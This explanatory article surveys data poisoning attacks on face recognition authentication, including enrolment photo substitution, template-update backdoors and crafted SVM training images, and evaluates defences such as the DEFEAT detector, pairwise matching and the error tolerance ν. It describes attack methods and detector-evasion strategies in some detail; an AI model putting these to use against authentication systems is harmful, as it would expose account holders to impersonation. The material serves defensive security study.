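# Defences against data poisoning in face recognition authentication systems

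## How face authentication learns, and where poisoned images can enter

Face authentication uses a camera image to decide whether a person may unlock a phone, approve a payment or enter a building. A shared recognition network learns to distinguish people by training on hundreds of thousands or millions of faces, and a much smaller model then learns a single user's face from perhaps ten to a hundred pictures. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker puts chosen images in the training data so that the system learns something its operator did not intend. A defence may keep these images out, limit their effect, or find the damage afterwards. It may also inconvenience the genuine user, usually through refused logins or extra steps.

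### One login, step by step

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the usual chain of components that processes a camera image, such as one taken to unlock a phone. A face detector, itself a neural network, draws a box around the face and marks five landmarks such as the eyes. Alignment then rotates and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet network from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors.

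The liveness check, another network, then estimates whether the camera is facing a living person or a printed photograph or replayed video. If the face passes, the recognition network turns it into an embedding, which in this chain is a list of 512 numbers. Through training, the network has learned to produce embeddings that are close together for images of the same person and far apart for images of different people. This also works for people who were not in the training data, so an operator can use one network for every user.

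In the final step, the system uses the user model to accept or reject the face. The simplest user model is a distance rule. The system computes the distance *d*(*e*₁, *e*₂) between the new embedding *e*₁ and the embedding *e*₂ stored at enrolment, and accepts the face if *d*(*e*₁, *e*₂) ≤ δ, where δ is the acceptance threshold. Other systems store several embeddings and measure the distance to their average or to the nearest of them. Others fit a small classifier, such as a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around one person's embeddings without pictures of anyone else. The stored embeddings, or the model fitted to them, are the user's template.

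This chain checks whether the face belongs to the claimed person, which Kilany and Mahfouz call verification, or one-to-one recognition. Identification is the one-to-many task of working out who someone is, as when an office door recognises any employee without a badge. Identification gives more chances for error. If a system wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000 against a single template, and the comparisons are independent, it will wrongly match nearly one stranger in ten when it searches 1,000 templates.

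### Four error rates

Two pictures of the same face never give the same embedding, because light, pose and camera noise vary. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in to government services, give this variation as the reason for having a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also refuses the user more often.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, takes its definitions from the international standards. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) defines the false accept rate as the proportion of transactions with a false identity claim that the system accepts, and the false reject rate as the proportion with a true claim that it rejects. A transaction can include several attempts, so a phone that allows three tries has one pair of error rates for each try and another for the whole login.

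A small hypothetical test that counts single attempts introduces the other two rates. A tester collects 200 attempts by a phone's owner, one attempt each by 1,000 strangers, and 50 attempts by one more person, the attacker, who wears no disguise.

| Situation | Strangers accepted, of 1,000 | Owner refused, of 200 | Attacker accepted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, clean template | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
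| Looser threshold, clean template | 10 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 0 (0%) |
| Looser threshold, poisoned template | 12 (1.2%) | 2 (1%) | 45 (90%) |

The strangers' column gives the false accept rate and the owner's column gives the false reject rate. With a clean template, both rates are 1% at the looser threshold, so the equal error rate is 1%. The last column is the attacker acceptance rate, the share of the attacker's own undisguised images that the system accepts as the victim. Poisoning raises this rate from zero to 90%, but the equal error rate is still between 1% and 1.2%. Replacing one of the 1,000 strangers with the attacker would not reveal the problem either, because a single attempt can change the false accept rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

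In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic measured this pattern on real faces. They enrolled each victim with 10 images, set the thresholds at the equal error rate, and added poisoned images to the template one at a time. With a user model that compares a new image only with the nearest stored one, two poisoned images raised the average attacker acceptance rate above 90%, while the false accept and false reject rates hardly changed. Operators therefore cannot use the usual accuracy figures to tell whether a system is safe from poisoning. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, but warns in the same document that this rate does not account for active impersonation.

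### Three places where images enter

The largest collection of images is the recognition network's training set. Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, used a network trained on over 3.3 million pictures of more than 9,000 people. Members of a data-collection team can add poisoned images to such a set directly. Outsiders can sometimes do so by leaving images on the web for a scraper to collect, a route that University of Maryland's *What are poisoning attacks?* describes. Many operators never see the training set because they get a finished network from a supplier, and a fault in that network affects every user who depends on it. Other components of the system have their own training sets. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how poisoned training data can make a liveness check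 accept one kind of spoof as a living face.

Enrolment uses far fewer photographs; Cole and colleagues used 10 per user. Their attacker breaks into the victim's home router, waits for the victim to register with a web service, and replaces some of the photographs in transit with pictures of the attacker. The person enrolling can also be the attacker, or an accomplice. The University of Maryland page gives the example of an employee who submits a poisoned photograph when the company collects pictures for its face recognition system.

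After enrolment, template updates add new images so that the template keeps up with beards, glasses and age. In their experiments, Lovisotto and colleagues added every accepted image to the 10 enrolled ones, with no upper limit, because Apple's Face ID updates in a similar way. Their attacker has no access to files or network traffic, but can add images to the template by standing in front of the camera and being accepted, and can do so for as long as the system keeps updating.

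How much one image can do depends heavily on how many others there are. Take a user model that stores the average *c* of *n* embeddings. Adding a poisoned embedding *x* changes the average to

*c* + (*x* − *c*)/(*n* + 1).

Adding one image to a template of 30 moves the template's average about 3% of the way towards the attacker's chosen point, compared with a millionth of the way for a template of a million images.

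A fitted boundary can shift far more than an average does. Garofalo (2018), in *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system*, fitted a one-class support vector machine with a 5% error tolerance and added a single crafted image. The mean error on separate test images rose from 3.3% to about 40% with 30 training images, and from 2.2% to about 15% with 90. In the smaller set, the same starting image raised the error only to about 8% when injected before the attacker had optimised it, so most of the increase came from the optimisation. These figures are close to the worst case, because the attacker knew the training images and all the settings.

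Adding more genuine images does not protect a user model that follows the nearest-image rule, because the system will still accept any image close enough to a single poisoned one. When Lovisotto and colleagues attacked FaceNet templates, adding one image made the system accept more than half of the attacker's images in 40% of attacker–victim pairs under the nearest-image rule and in 1% under the average rule.

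A few poisoned images can compromise a network even when the training set is huge, because a large network can learn a rare pattern separately without changing its other behaviour. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor, a hidden weakness the attacker can use later, with 5 images among about 600,000. A backdoor that responds to a pattern, such as a certain pair of glasses, took around 50 images, fewer than one in 10,000, and worked more than 90% of the time. The networks in that experiment sorted faces into a fixed list of people, so the exact counts do not carry over to networks that produce embeddings for anyone, but a small share of poisoned images is a risk for those networks too.

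### What attackers want, and what they know

Some attackers want to lock the user out. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) calls this an availability attack, and calls an attack that produces the answers the attacker wants an integrity attack. The crudest integrity attack opens the account to strangers in general. Garofalo's attacker tried to cause both harms at once by maximising the total number of errors. At the 5% tolerance, with 30 training images, the poisoned model accepted about 44% of strangers' images.

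Damage on that scale tends to be noticed. A user whose phone keeps rejecting them will enrol again, and Lovisotto and colleagues point out that this ends the attacker's access. A patient attacker would rather gain access for one person and leave all other results unchanged. Cole and colleagues call this targeted poisoning and consider it extremely hard to detect because overall accuracy does not fall.

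An attacker may or may not need a trigger to gain this kind of access. The template attack of Lovisotto and colleagues needs none, and the attacker's bare face eventually opens the account. Le Roux and colleagues study an attack with a trigger, in which an insider enrols while wearing a pattern that a poisoned network responds to. Any accomplice who later wears the same pattern can log in as the insider. Testing with many ordinary faces could reveal the first attack only if the attacker's face happened to be among them, and the second only if someone in the test wore the trigger.

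Unlike poisoning, an evasion attack leaves the system unchanged and alters what the camera sees, for instance with a mask or specially coloured glasses. The disguise has to work at every login, whereas after a successful poisoning the attacker needs no disguise, or only the trigger. One attack can use both methods. The attacker in *Biometric Backdoors* wears a series of computer-designed glasses to get images accepted into the template, and takes them off once the template has shifted far enough.

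Defences against disguises therefore solve only part of the problem. Cole and colleagues note that adversarial training, which trains a network on examples of disguised or altered faces, does nothing against their enrolment attack. The injected pictures are normal photographs of a normal face, and the system cannot identify the attacker's face in advance.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and watch the result. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Lovisotto and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the recognition network and the update rule but had only one photograph of the victim. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with ten poisoned images. The success rate dropped to around 15% when the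 attacker didn't know the network.

Keeping the network secret evidently helps against that attack, but not against the enrolment attack through the home router, which requires no knowledge of the server. Chen and colleagues likewise planted their backdoors without knowing the model or its other training images. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and plans around it. NIST includes this case under white-box attacks and says one of the main reasons to study such attacks is to evaluate defences.

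### Training choices and tuning choices

The operator makes decisions at two stages. At the training stage, the operator chooses what model to fit, which images to fit it to, and how many of those images it may treat as errors. These choices include the rules for admitting enrolment photographs and, in a one-class support vector machine, the error tolerance ν, which caps the fraction of training images that may fall outside the accepted region. Changing any of them requires refitting the model. At the tuning stage, after the model has been fitted, the operator calibrates its scores, sets the acceptance threshold, and chooses operating settings such as the number of failed attempts allowed.

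In one of Garofalo's experiments, on a classifier that told two people apart, calibration used an S-shaped curve with two constants to turn the raw score into a probability. A cut-off of 80% or 85% seemed sensible for a real login, and an operator can change it at any time. But the software computed the two constants from data while it trained the classifier, so poisoned images in that data could also change the curve.

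Carefully tuning the distance threshold does not repair a poisoned template. Lovisotto and colleagues chose their thresholds from more than 100,000 login attempts involving 100 people who played no part in the attack, so no poisoned image had influenced the thresholds. The attack still worked because the system kept applying the same threshold to a template that had moved. A stricter threshold should force the attacker to take smaller steps, but it also makes the system refuse the user's own logins more often.

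Operators decide on the user model before the recognition network because every operator has to set one, whereas many buy the network ready-made. The user model is also far easier to correct, since refitting it takes a few dozen embeddings, while retraining the network can take millions of images.

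## Checking enrolment photographs before the system learns from them

The enrolment photographs used to fit a user model are supposed to show one person. Cole and colleagues tested what happens when they show two, and built two detectors that screen the photographs before the system registers the user.

### Two people in one enrolment

The experiments used two public collections of face photographs. FEI has 200 people with 14 photographs each, mostly against a white background. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has photographs of celebrities in varied settings, and the team kept the 158 people with at least ten photographs. They divided the people in each collection into equal groups of victims, attackers and people whom nobody attacked. Each victim enrolled with ten photographs, some of which the team replaced with ordinary photographs of one attacker.

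The team tested the attack with attackers picked at random, who could differ from the victim in sex, race and age, and with attackers who looked like the victim, such as a brother. The more photographs the attacker injected, the more often the system mistook the attacker for the victim. With five photographs of each person, it recognised more than 90% of both people's new photographs as the victim, in both collections. Lookalikes had no significant advantage over random strangers, and the system sometimes recognised the attacker more reliably than the victim.

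These rates were measured on single photographs, each of which a support vector machine assigned to an enrolled user, so they don't show what share of logins would succeed at a strict acceptance threshold. An experiment on voices comes closer to measuring that. In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) replaced half of each victim's enrolment recordings and compared the attacker's voice with the average of the enrolled embeddings. Without any change to the recognition network, the attacker got into between 88% and 99.7% of accounts, depending on the network and the data. Replacing half the recordings leaves the average about as close to the attacker's voice as to the victim's.

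Cole and colleagues also tested BioID, a commercial face authentication app. A woman enrolled her face, and then a man enrolled his in the same account, to simulate the injection of photographs over the network. Both could log in afterwards. One pair of people is too few to estimate a success rate, but the app evidently did not require the two faces to match. In its current developer documentation, *Face Recognition Method Enroll*, BioID tells customers that all the faces should belong to the same person. The page lists checks that an image contains exactly one face and that the software can extract features from it, but no check that the images match one another. The service may have checks that the page leaves out.

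### Why checks for tampering miss the attack

Many defences against poisoning look for signs of manipulation, such as a trigger stamped on the image or training examples that sharply raise the model's error. The attacker's photographs have no trigger, and the only thing wrong with them is that they are in someone else's account. Each one would be acceptable in the attacker's own enrolment.

Adversarial training also fails, because the operator doesn't know the attacker's face in advance. A liveness check doesn't help if the attacker sends pictures of a living face.

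Li and colleagues measured this gap for voices. They trained DeepSonar, a detector of synthetic speech, which caught 93.9% of the accounts that contained cloned voices but 5% of those where the attacker had injected real recordings of their own voice.

### Measuring the distances between photographs

A detector for this attack has to compare the photographs with each other. The simpler of the two that Cole and colleagues built works on distances between FaceNet embeddings, which are lists of 128 numbers. It subtracts one list from the other and adds up the absolute differences, written ‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ‖₁. For each user it then calculates three values:

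- the largest distance between any two of the user's own embeddings, max ‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ‖₁ over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*
- the smallest distance between one of the user's embeddings and one of anybody else's
- a mean distance, which the paper's text describes as a distance to other users and a figure caption as a distance within the user's own set.

Embeddings of two people's photographs should be more spread out than embeddings of one person's, so the largest internal distance should increase. A wider spread should also bring some of the embeddings closer to other users. The detector treats the three values as a point and finds the five nearest points among examples already labelled as attacked or clean. It gives the new enrolment the most common label among those five.

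This worked perfectly on FEI with random attackers. It did worse on LFW, where photographs of the same celebrity can vary widely in lighting and background. The largest distance depends only on the least similar pair, so one odd photograph of the genuine user can be mistaken for an attacker's. Cole and colleagues also suspect that the largest internal and smallest external distances are strongly correlated, in which case the second adds little information.

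### DEFEAT

The second detector, DEFEAT, uses a neural network to learn the difference between clean and attacked enrolments. It joins two embeddings from the same enrolment into a list of 256 numbers and passes the list through 25 layers of 256 units each. It then outputs the probability that the enrolment contains an attacker's photographs. Joining the embeddings in pairs worked much better than feeding them in one at a time.

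A nearest-neighbour rule then makes the final decision by combining the network's probability, the three distance values and the entropy of the embeddings, a measure of how much information they contain. The probability has the greatest weight and the entropy only about 5%. A check takes around 70 milliseconds per photograph, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

Cole and colleagues plot most of their accuracy figures without printing the exact values, but their text gives these ranges:

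| Test | Simple detector | DEFEAT |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, 1 to 5 of 10 photographs injected | Generally below DEFEAT | Above 90% throughout |
| LFW, close to 5 of 10 injected | Generally below DEFEAT | Above 99% |
| FEI, random attacker, 5 of 10 injected | 100% | 100% |
| False alarm rate, both collections | 0–2.04% | 0–1.11% |

Accuracy is highest near five injected photographs partly because that number creates the most mixed pairs, in which one photograph shows the attacker and the other shows the real user. Ten photographs form 45 pairs. If *k* of them show the attacker, *k*(10 − *k*) pairs are mixed, which is 9 pairs for one injected photograph and 25 for five. An attacker who injects enough photographs to get reliable access therefore also leaves the most mixed pairs as evidence.

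A detector that flagged every photograph would score 67% for accuracy, because the test photographs came in equal numbers from victims, attackers and unattacked users, and those from both victims and attackers counted as infected. The false alarm rates seem to come from small samples, since 1.11% is one in 90 and 2.04% is one in 49. If DEFEAT raised one false alarm in 90 trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

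A more serious problem is that the team apparently tested the detectors on the same people whose photographs were used to train them. By the paper's description, ten photographs of each person were used for training and the rest for testing. A real service needs to screen people who were not in the training data.

In the training data, the team labelled two photographs of a victim as infected if the victim's enrolment had been under attack, even though both showed the right person. They hypothesised that when the recognition network learns from a mixed enrolment, it picks out features that the two people share. That could happen if the network went on training during enrolment. But a fixed network computes each embedding from a single photograph, so the victim's embeddings would be the same with or without an attack. A model could then learn these labels only by memorising who the victims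 were, which would raise its score in a test on the same people. The paper describes FaceNet, the recognition network, as pre-trained but also describes feeding the mixed enrolments into it for training, so it is unclear whether the network was fixed.

Li and colleagues, who include one of DEFEAT's designers, point out that commercial voice systems keep the network fixed during enrolment because retraining would keep the user waiting. They tested a network resembling DEFEAT on voice accounts. With 5% of accounts under attack, it was 63.9% accurate and raised false alarms on 37% of normal accounts. With 10% under attack, accuracy fell to 52.9% and false alarms rose to 47.8%. The test is somewhat unfair to DEFEAT, because the network they tested took single embeddings and had no final nearest-neighbour step.

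Their redesigned detector, Guardian, did much better. It interleaves two embeddings in a grid so that the network can compare them number by number, and it combines the results from ten random pairs. Guardian caught 95.2% of attacked accounts with 5.7% false alarms. When the recognition network itself had not been poisoned, a closer match to enrolment substitution, it caught 98.1% with 3.1% false alarms. Comparing pairs seems to carry over to another biometric, although the original network design does not, at least in the stripped-down form that Li and colleagues tried. Even Guardian's false alarm rate is well above the 1.11% reported for faces.

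### How many alarms would be real

Even a rate of 1.11% is high for a large service. Suppose that one million people enrol and 100 of them are under attack, though nobody has published a real figure for attacks. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms at DEFEAT's highest reported rate.

| Enrolments | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 under attack (assumed) | 90 | 10 |
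| 999,900 genuine | 11,099 | 988,801 |

If attackers targeted 100 of a million enrolments, DEFEAT would raise 11,189 alarms, of which about one in 124 would be real. The simple detector, with a false alarm rate of 2.04%, would raise about 20,400 false alarms, and Guardian, at 3.1%, about 31,000. For half of DEFEAT's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. If attackers targeted 10,000 enrolments instead, about 45% of the unchanged detector's alarms would be real.

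The example also treats 1.11% as a rate per enrolment, although Cole and colleagues define their measures per photograph. If a service raised an alarm whenever it flagged at least one of a user's ten photographs, and the errors were independent, about 10.6% of genuine users would trigger a false alarm.

Cole and colleagues suggest that a human expert look at the flagged photographs. If each case took two minutes, the 11,189 alarms would take about 373 hours. The service would also have to keep the photographs until the review, and according to the paper, most face recognition services store only the extracted features. Asking everyone whose photographs were flagged to enrol again would take less work, but it would inconvenience about 1.1% of genuine users. They would need to use a different connection, because an attacker who still controls the home router could inject the same photographs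 again.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

Cole and colleagues argue that DEFEAT would withstand an adaptive attacker, though they did not test this. The attacker would need photographs that FaceNet recognises as the victim, that DEFEAT's network gives a low probability of infection, and that keep the distance values normal. Fooling one network is already hard, so Cole and colleagues expect fooling two in a row to be very challenging if not impossible.

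Experience with similar defences gives little support for this argument. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the manipulated-image detectors they examined. They added the detector to the attacker's objective, so that a single optimisation searched for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The same method applies to a second network, which adds another condition to the search.

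More recent work on faces has similar results. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a reflection in front of the camera to fool face recognition, liveness detection and a detector of morphs (blends of two faces) at the same time. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) tests a system that checks whether someone has manipulated a published face. An attack on the system's template comparison also fooled a learned detector that used the same record. That detector's score fell to 0.081, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a detector that used only the image still scored 0.994. DEFEAT takes FaceNet's embeddings as its input, so an attacker who can control the embeddings largely controls what DEFEAT receives. A detector that works from the photographs would be a more independent second check.

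Li and colleagues tried to train a generator that would fool the voice recognition network, Guardian and the synthetic speech detector DeepSonar together, but the training did not converge even with full knowledge of all three. A much simpler attack, injecting cloned recordings of the victim's voice, was enough to defeat Guardian alone, which caught only 13.6% of the attacked accounts. Its overall accuracy was still 95.3% because 95% of the accounts were normal. DeepSonar caught most of these fakes, so it made up for Guardian's weakness in this case.

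An operator should therefore treat DEFEAT's reported accuracy as applying to attackers who don't know about the defence. An attacker without access to the networks would have to build the images using a copy, which is harder. In Lovisotto and colleagues' attack on template updates, success rates fell steeply under that condition.

### Matching the photographs against each other

The recognition network is already used to tell whether two photographs show the same person, so the operator can apply it to the enrolment photographs before creating the template. This check may be enough to detect most of this attack without a special detector.

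The best current networks are accurate enough to make this attractive. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, list five algorithms that fail to match about 0.21% of pairs of police photographs of the same person, at a threshold that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of same-sex strangers.

Requiring all 45 pairs to match would still be too strict, because it would reject about 9% of genuine enrolments if errors were independent. A looser rule is that every photograph must match at least five of the other nine. If the ten photographs show two people whose faces don't match, the smaller group has at most five photographs. Each of those matches at most four others, so the rule catches the mixture whatever the proportions. A genuine user fails only if a photograph is so poor that it matches fewer than five others, and the system can then ask for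 that photograph again. An attacker could get past the rule by replacing all ten photographs, but the victim would then be unable to log in and would probably complain.

Cole and colleagues did not test a rule of this kind. They consider distance comparisons insufficient, but their own results leave room for doubt. The FaceNet model they used had an accuracy of 99.65% on LFW, which should be enough to separate most attackers from most victims. In their two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the attacker's photographs also tended to form a separate cluster. The simple detector may have failed because it relied on the single largest distance, or because training on mixed enrolments had moved the two people's embeddings closer together. Counting matches with a fixed network avoids both problems.

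The voice study suggests that a pairwise check will still miss some attackers. Li and colleagues averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs in an account and set a threshold that 95% of normal accounts passed. Guardian, a learned detector, caught 27% of the attackers who got past this check. Averaging is a weaker test than counting matches, because many similar pairs can offset a few dissimilar ones. Even so, a learned detector may be worth adding where an operator can tolerate the extra alarms.

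Close relatives are harder to tell apart. The five algorithms in the study by Hanaoka and colleagues wrongly matched more than 99% of pairs of identical twins and around 80% of pairs of same-sex fraternal twins. The study found that a threshold strict enough to separate twins would reject too many genuine users to be practical. Enrolment poisoning adds little to this risk, since a twin who matches the user could usually open the account anyway. Blended or altered images are more worrying, because an attacker could design them to match both the genuine user and someone else. The matching rule cannot stop such images, so the operator needs some control over where images come from.

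### Controlling how the photographs arrive

Showing users the photographs for approval is inexpensive, but Cole and colleagues give two reasons to expect little from it. A careless user may approve the set without noticing one or two wrong faces, and an attacker who controls the connection can hide those pictures from the user. Encryption stops the attacker from reading or changing the traffic, unless the attacker tricks the user into accepting a false security certificate. An app that accepts only the operator's own certificate takes that decision away from the user.

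Supervised capture deals with the problem more directly. A member of staff watching the camera would have noticed the man in the BioID test. Supervision is practical for an office that issues badges in person, but expensive for a web service with millions of users. It also doesn't protect the photographs after the camera has taken them.

Some organisations control the device and the person's login instead. The University of Passau's *Windows Hello for Business (WHfB)* allows staff to set up face login only on university-managed work devices, and they must already have another working login method, such as an authenticator app. Students can't use it. These rules make it harder for a stranger to start an enrolment, but they don't establish whose face is in front of the camera.

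A protected channel between the camera and the matching software makes it harder to swap images in transit. In Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, the camera writes face data to a region of memory that the rest of Windows cannot access, and the face matching runs in the same isolated environment. An attacker who controls the operating system then has much less opportunity to substitute a photograph. Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security* reports that this mode doesn't support external face login cameras, which rules out many desktop computers. The protection applies only to login on the device itself, so a web service that receives uploaded photographs would need its own equivalent.

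No team appears to have repeated the DEFEAT experiment on faces in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has concentrated on related weaknesses, such as the training data of liveness checks in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. The closest finding to enrolment substitution came in 2025 from the German security company ERNW, whose *Windows Hello for Business* reports that someone with administrator rights on a computer can plant their own face template in another person's account. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security commissioned the research, and ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026) announces the full 170-page analysis.

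Screening enrolment photographs cannot catch a planted template, because the attacker submits no photographs to the victim's enrolment, so the stored template needs its own protection. According to BioID's *BWS 3 Face Recognition*, the company's service digitally signs every template and verifies the signature each time it loads one. This should expose changes made by anyone without the signing key.

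The same page describes one template format that keeps all the embeddings from enrolment and another that also keeps small versions of the photographs. Either would let an operator check old enrolments again with a better detector. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that people who alter their online photographs to confuse face recognition have to commit to one alteration, while those running the face recognition can wait for better technology. An attacker who has injected photographs into an enrolment is in the same position, but may have been using the account for months before the operator checks again. Keeping the data would also expose more of each user's biometric information in a breach.

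## Setting how many training errors the user model tolerates

Some poisoned photographs will get past any enrolment check, so the operator also has to decide how far one training image can move the boundary around the owner's face. In a one-class support vector machine, the error tolerance ν controls this. Garofalo's thesis tested one crafted image against 16 combinations of ν and training set size. The error rose to about 40% in the most vulnerable combination, a 5% tolerance with 30 training images. In the most resistant, it was 2%, barely higher than without an attack. But a high tolerance also makes the system refuse its owner more often, which is largely obscured in the thesis's overall error figures.

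### Fitting a boundary around one person

*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) presents the one-class support vector machine, which is designed to learn from examples of a single source and find a simple region that will contain most new examples from that source. The operator chooses in advance what share, ν, may fall outside. This conference paper describes ν as the probability of falling outside, while *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) describes it as an upper limit on that probability. Either way, ν roughly indicates how often the fitted boundary will exclude the owner.

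Garofalo's system represented each face as an embedding of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1, so every face is a point on a sphere. The machine learns a direction *w* and an offset ρ, and accepts a new embedding *x* if *w*·*x* ≥ ρ. Since *w*·*x* grows as *x* gets closer to the direction of *w*, the accepted faces fill a round patch of the sphere centred on that direction.

Some of the owner's own training images may end up outside the patch. These are the training errors. The slack ξᵢ measures how far image *i* falls short of the boundary, and is zero for an image inside it. To fit the model to *n* images, the software solves this problem:

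minimise ½‖*w*‖² + (1/(ν*n*)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to *w*·*x*ᵢ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every image *i*.

The last term favours a high offset, which makes the boundary stricter. The middle term penalises every image left outside. The first term stops the software from raising the offset indefinitely by making *w* longer. If ν is small, the penalty for slack is high and the patch expands to include nearly every training image. A larger ν lowers the penalty, so the patch can shrink around most of the images.

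Garofalo used the linear version of the method. Other versions first map the embeddings into another space, which allows more complicated boundaries.

### The limit on each image's weight

The same problem has a second form, called the dual, which gives each training image a weight. To derive it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to the boundary condition for image *i* and another, βᵢ ≥ 0, to the condition ξᵢ ≥ 0. At the best solution the derivatives with respect to *w*, ρ and ξᵢ are all zero, which gives three equations:

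- *w* = Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ
- Σ αᵢ = 1
- αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(ν*n*)

The first two equations make *w* a weighted average of the training embeddings. The third limits each image's weight to at most 1/(ν*n*), because βᵢ cannot be negative.

This limit is why ν bounds both the number of training errors, which are images outside the boundary, and the number of support vectors, which are images with a weight above zero. Every image outside the boundary has the maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so at most ν*n* images can be outside. It also takes at least ν*n* images to reach a total of 1, so at least that many must be support vectors. With 30 images and ν = 0.20, at most six can be training errors and at least six must be support vectors. With ν = 0.05, at most one image can be outside.

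An image left outside the boundary still influences the model. It has the largest weight that any image can have, and it pulls *w* towards itself. An operator who reads "tolerates 20% errors" as "ignores the worst 20% of images" will overestimate the protection.

Among the weights that satisfy the equations above, the fitting procedure chooses those that make *w* as short as possible. Averaging embeddings gives a shorter *w* when they point in different directions, so the procedure gives more weight to unusual images, which poisoned images usually are.

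In a simplified case, all the owner's embeddings point in the same direction and a single poisoned one points at right angles to them. Without a limit, the poisoned image gets half the total weight and tilts *w* by 45°. A limit of 0.4 reduces the tilt to 34°, a limit of 0.2 to 14°, and a limit of 0.056 to 3°. The patch also has to widen by the same angle to keep the owner inside, so a larger tilt leaves more room for strangers.

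A two-class support vector machine, which separates two sets of labelled examples, has a similar setting called *C*. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write its objective as

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *yᵢ* is the label, +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the classifier's raw score. In the dual, every weight lies between 0 and *C*. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, whose attack Garofalo adapted, sort the training points by these weights. Points with no weight are held in reserve, points on the margin have a weight between 0 and *C*, and errors have a weight of exactly *C*.

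So *C* caps the weight of each image, as 1/(ν*n*) does in the one-class machine. An operator can restrain single images by lowering *C* or raising ν. In the two-class machine, each class's weights must have the same total, but the weights need not add up to 1, so *C* alone does not fix the largest share of the total weight that one image can have.

Developers who do not set ν get their software's default. *scikits.learn.svm.OneClassSVM*, the documentation for an early version of the widely used scikit-learn library, lists a default of 0.5. With 30 training images, that value would cap the weight of any single image at 0.067, but it could also leave half of the owner's training images outside the boundary.

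### One crafted image against sixteen settings

Garofalo took about 5,000 photographs of 46 celebrities from FaceScrub, a public collection, and turned them into embeddings with OpenFace, an open-source recognition library. The same celebrity served as the owner in every group, and the other 45 were strangers, in five groups of nine. For each group, Garofalo randomly divided the images into training, validation and test sets ten times. The validation and test sets had about 500 images each.

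The attacker knew the training images, the network's outputs and the value of ν. For each attack, Garofalo tried 15 starting images, labelled them as the owner, and adjusted the embedding to increase the errors on the validation set. In the table below, "unadjusted" is the error after adding a starting image as it was, and "optimised" is the error after the adjustment. All errors are averages on validation images. The rows run from the highest weight limit to the lowest. The thesis does not report these limits, which are calculated here as 1/(ν*n*).

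| Weight limit (calculated) | ν | Training images | Clean error | Unadjusted | Optimised | Strangers accepted, clean | Strangers accepted, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.05 | 30 | 3.46% | 8.86% | 41.04% | 0.71% | 43.62% |
| 0.400 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.84% | 7.63% | 35.07% | 1.71% | 37.16% |
| 0.333 | 0.10 | 30 | 3.09% | 4.67% | 23.22% | 0.35% | 22.91% |
| 0.286 | 0.05 | 70 | 2.65% | 6.31% | 24.69% | 1.89% | 25.70% |
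| 0.222 | 0.05 | 90 | 2.16% | 4.39% | 15.82% | 1.64% | 16.17% |
| 0.222 | 0.15 | 30 | 3.29% | 4.12% | 10.94% | 0.51% | 8.84% |
| 0.200 | 0.10 | 50 | 2.29% | 2.91% | 9.76% | 0.43% | 8.70% |
| 0.167 | 0.20 | 30 | 3.57% | 3.61% | 6.42% | 0.15% | 2.34% |
| 0.143 | 0.10 | 70 | 1.89% | 2.44% | 5.73% | 0.62% | 4.60% |
| 0.133 | 0.15 | 50 | 2.30% | 2.59% | 4.50% | 0.32% | 2.35% |
| 0.111 | 0.10 | 90 | 1.45% | 1.58% | 3.89% | 0.68% | 3.17% |
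| 0.100 | 0.20 | 50 | 2.58% | 2.73% | 3.68% | 0.14% | 0.76% |
| 0.095 | 0.15 | 70 | 1.69% | 1.93% | 3.16% | 0.28% | 1.77% |
| 0.074 | 0.15 | 90 | 1.47% | 1.62% | 2.44% | 0.29% | 1.16% |
| 0.071 | 0.20 | 70 | 1.92% | 2.01% | 2.58% | 0.14% | 0.50% |
| 0.056 | 0.20 | 90 | 1.59% | 1.67% | 1.98% | 0.17% | 0.45% |

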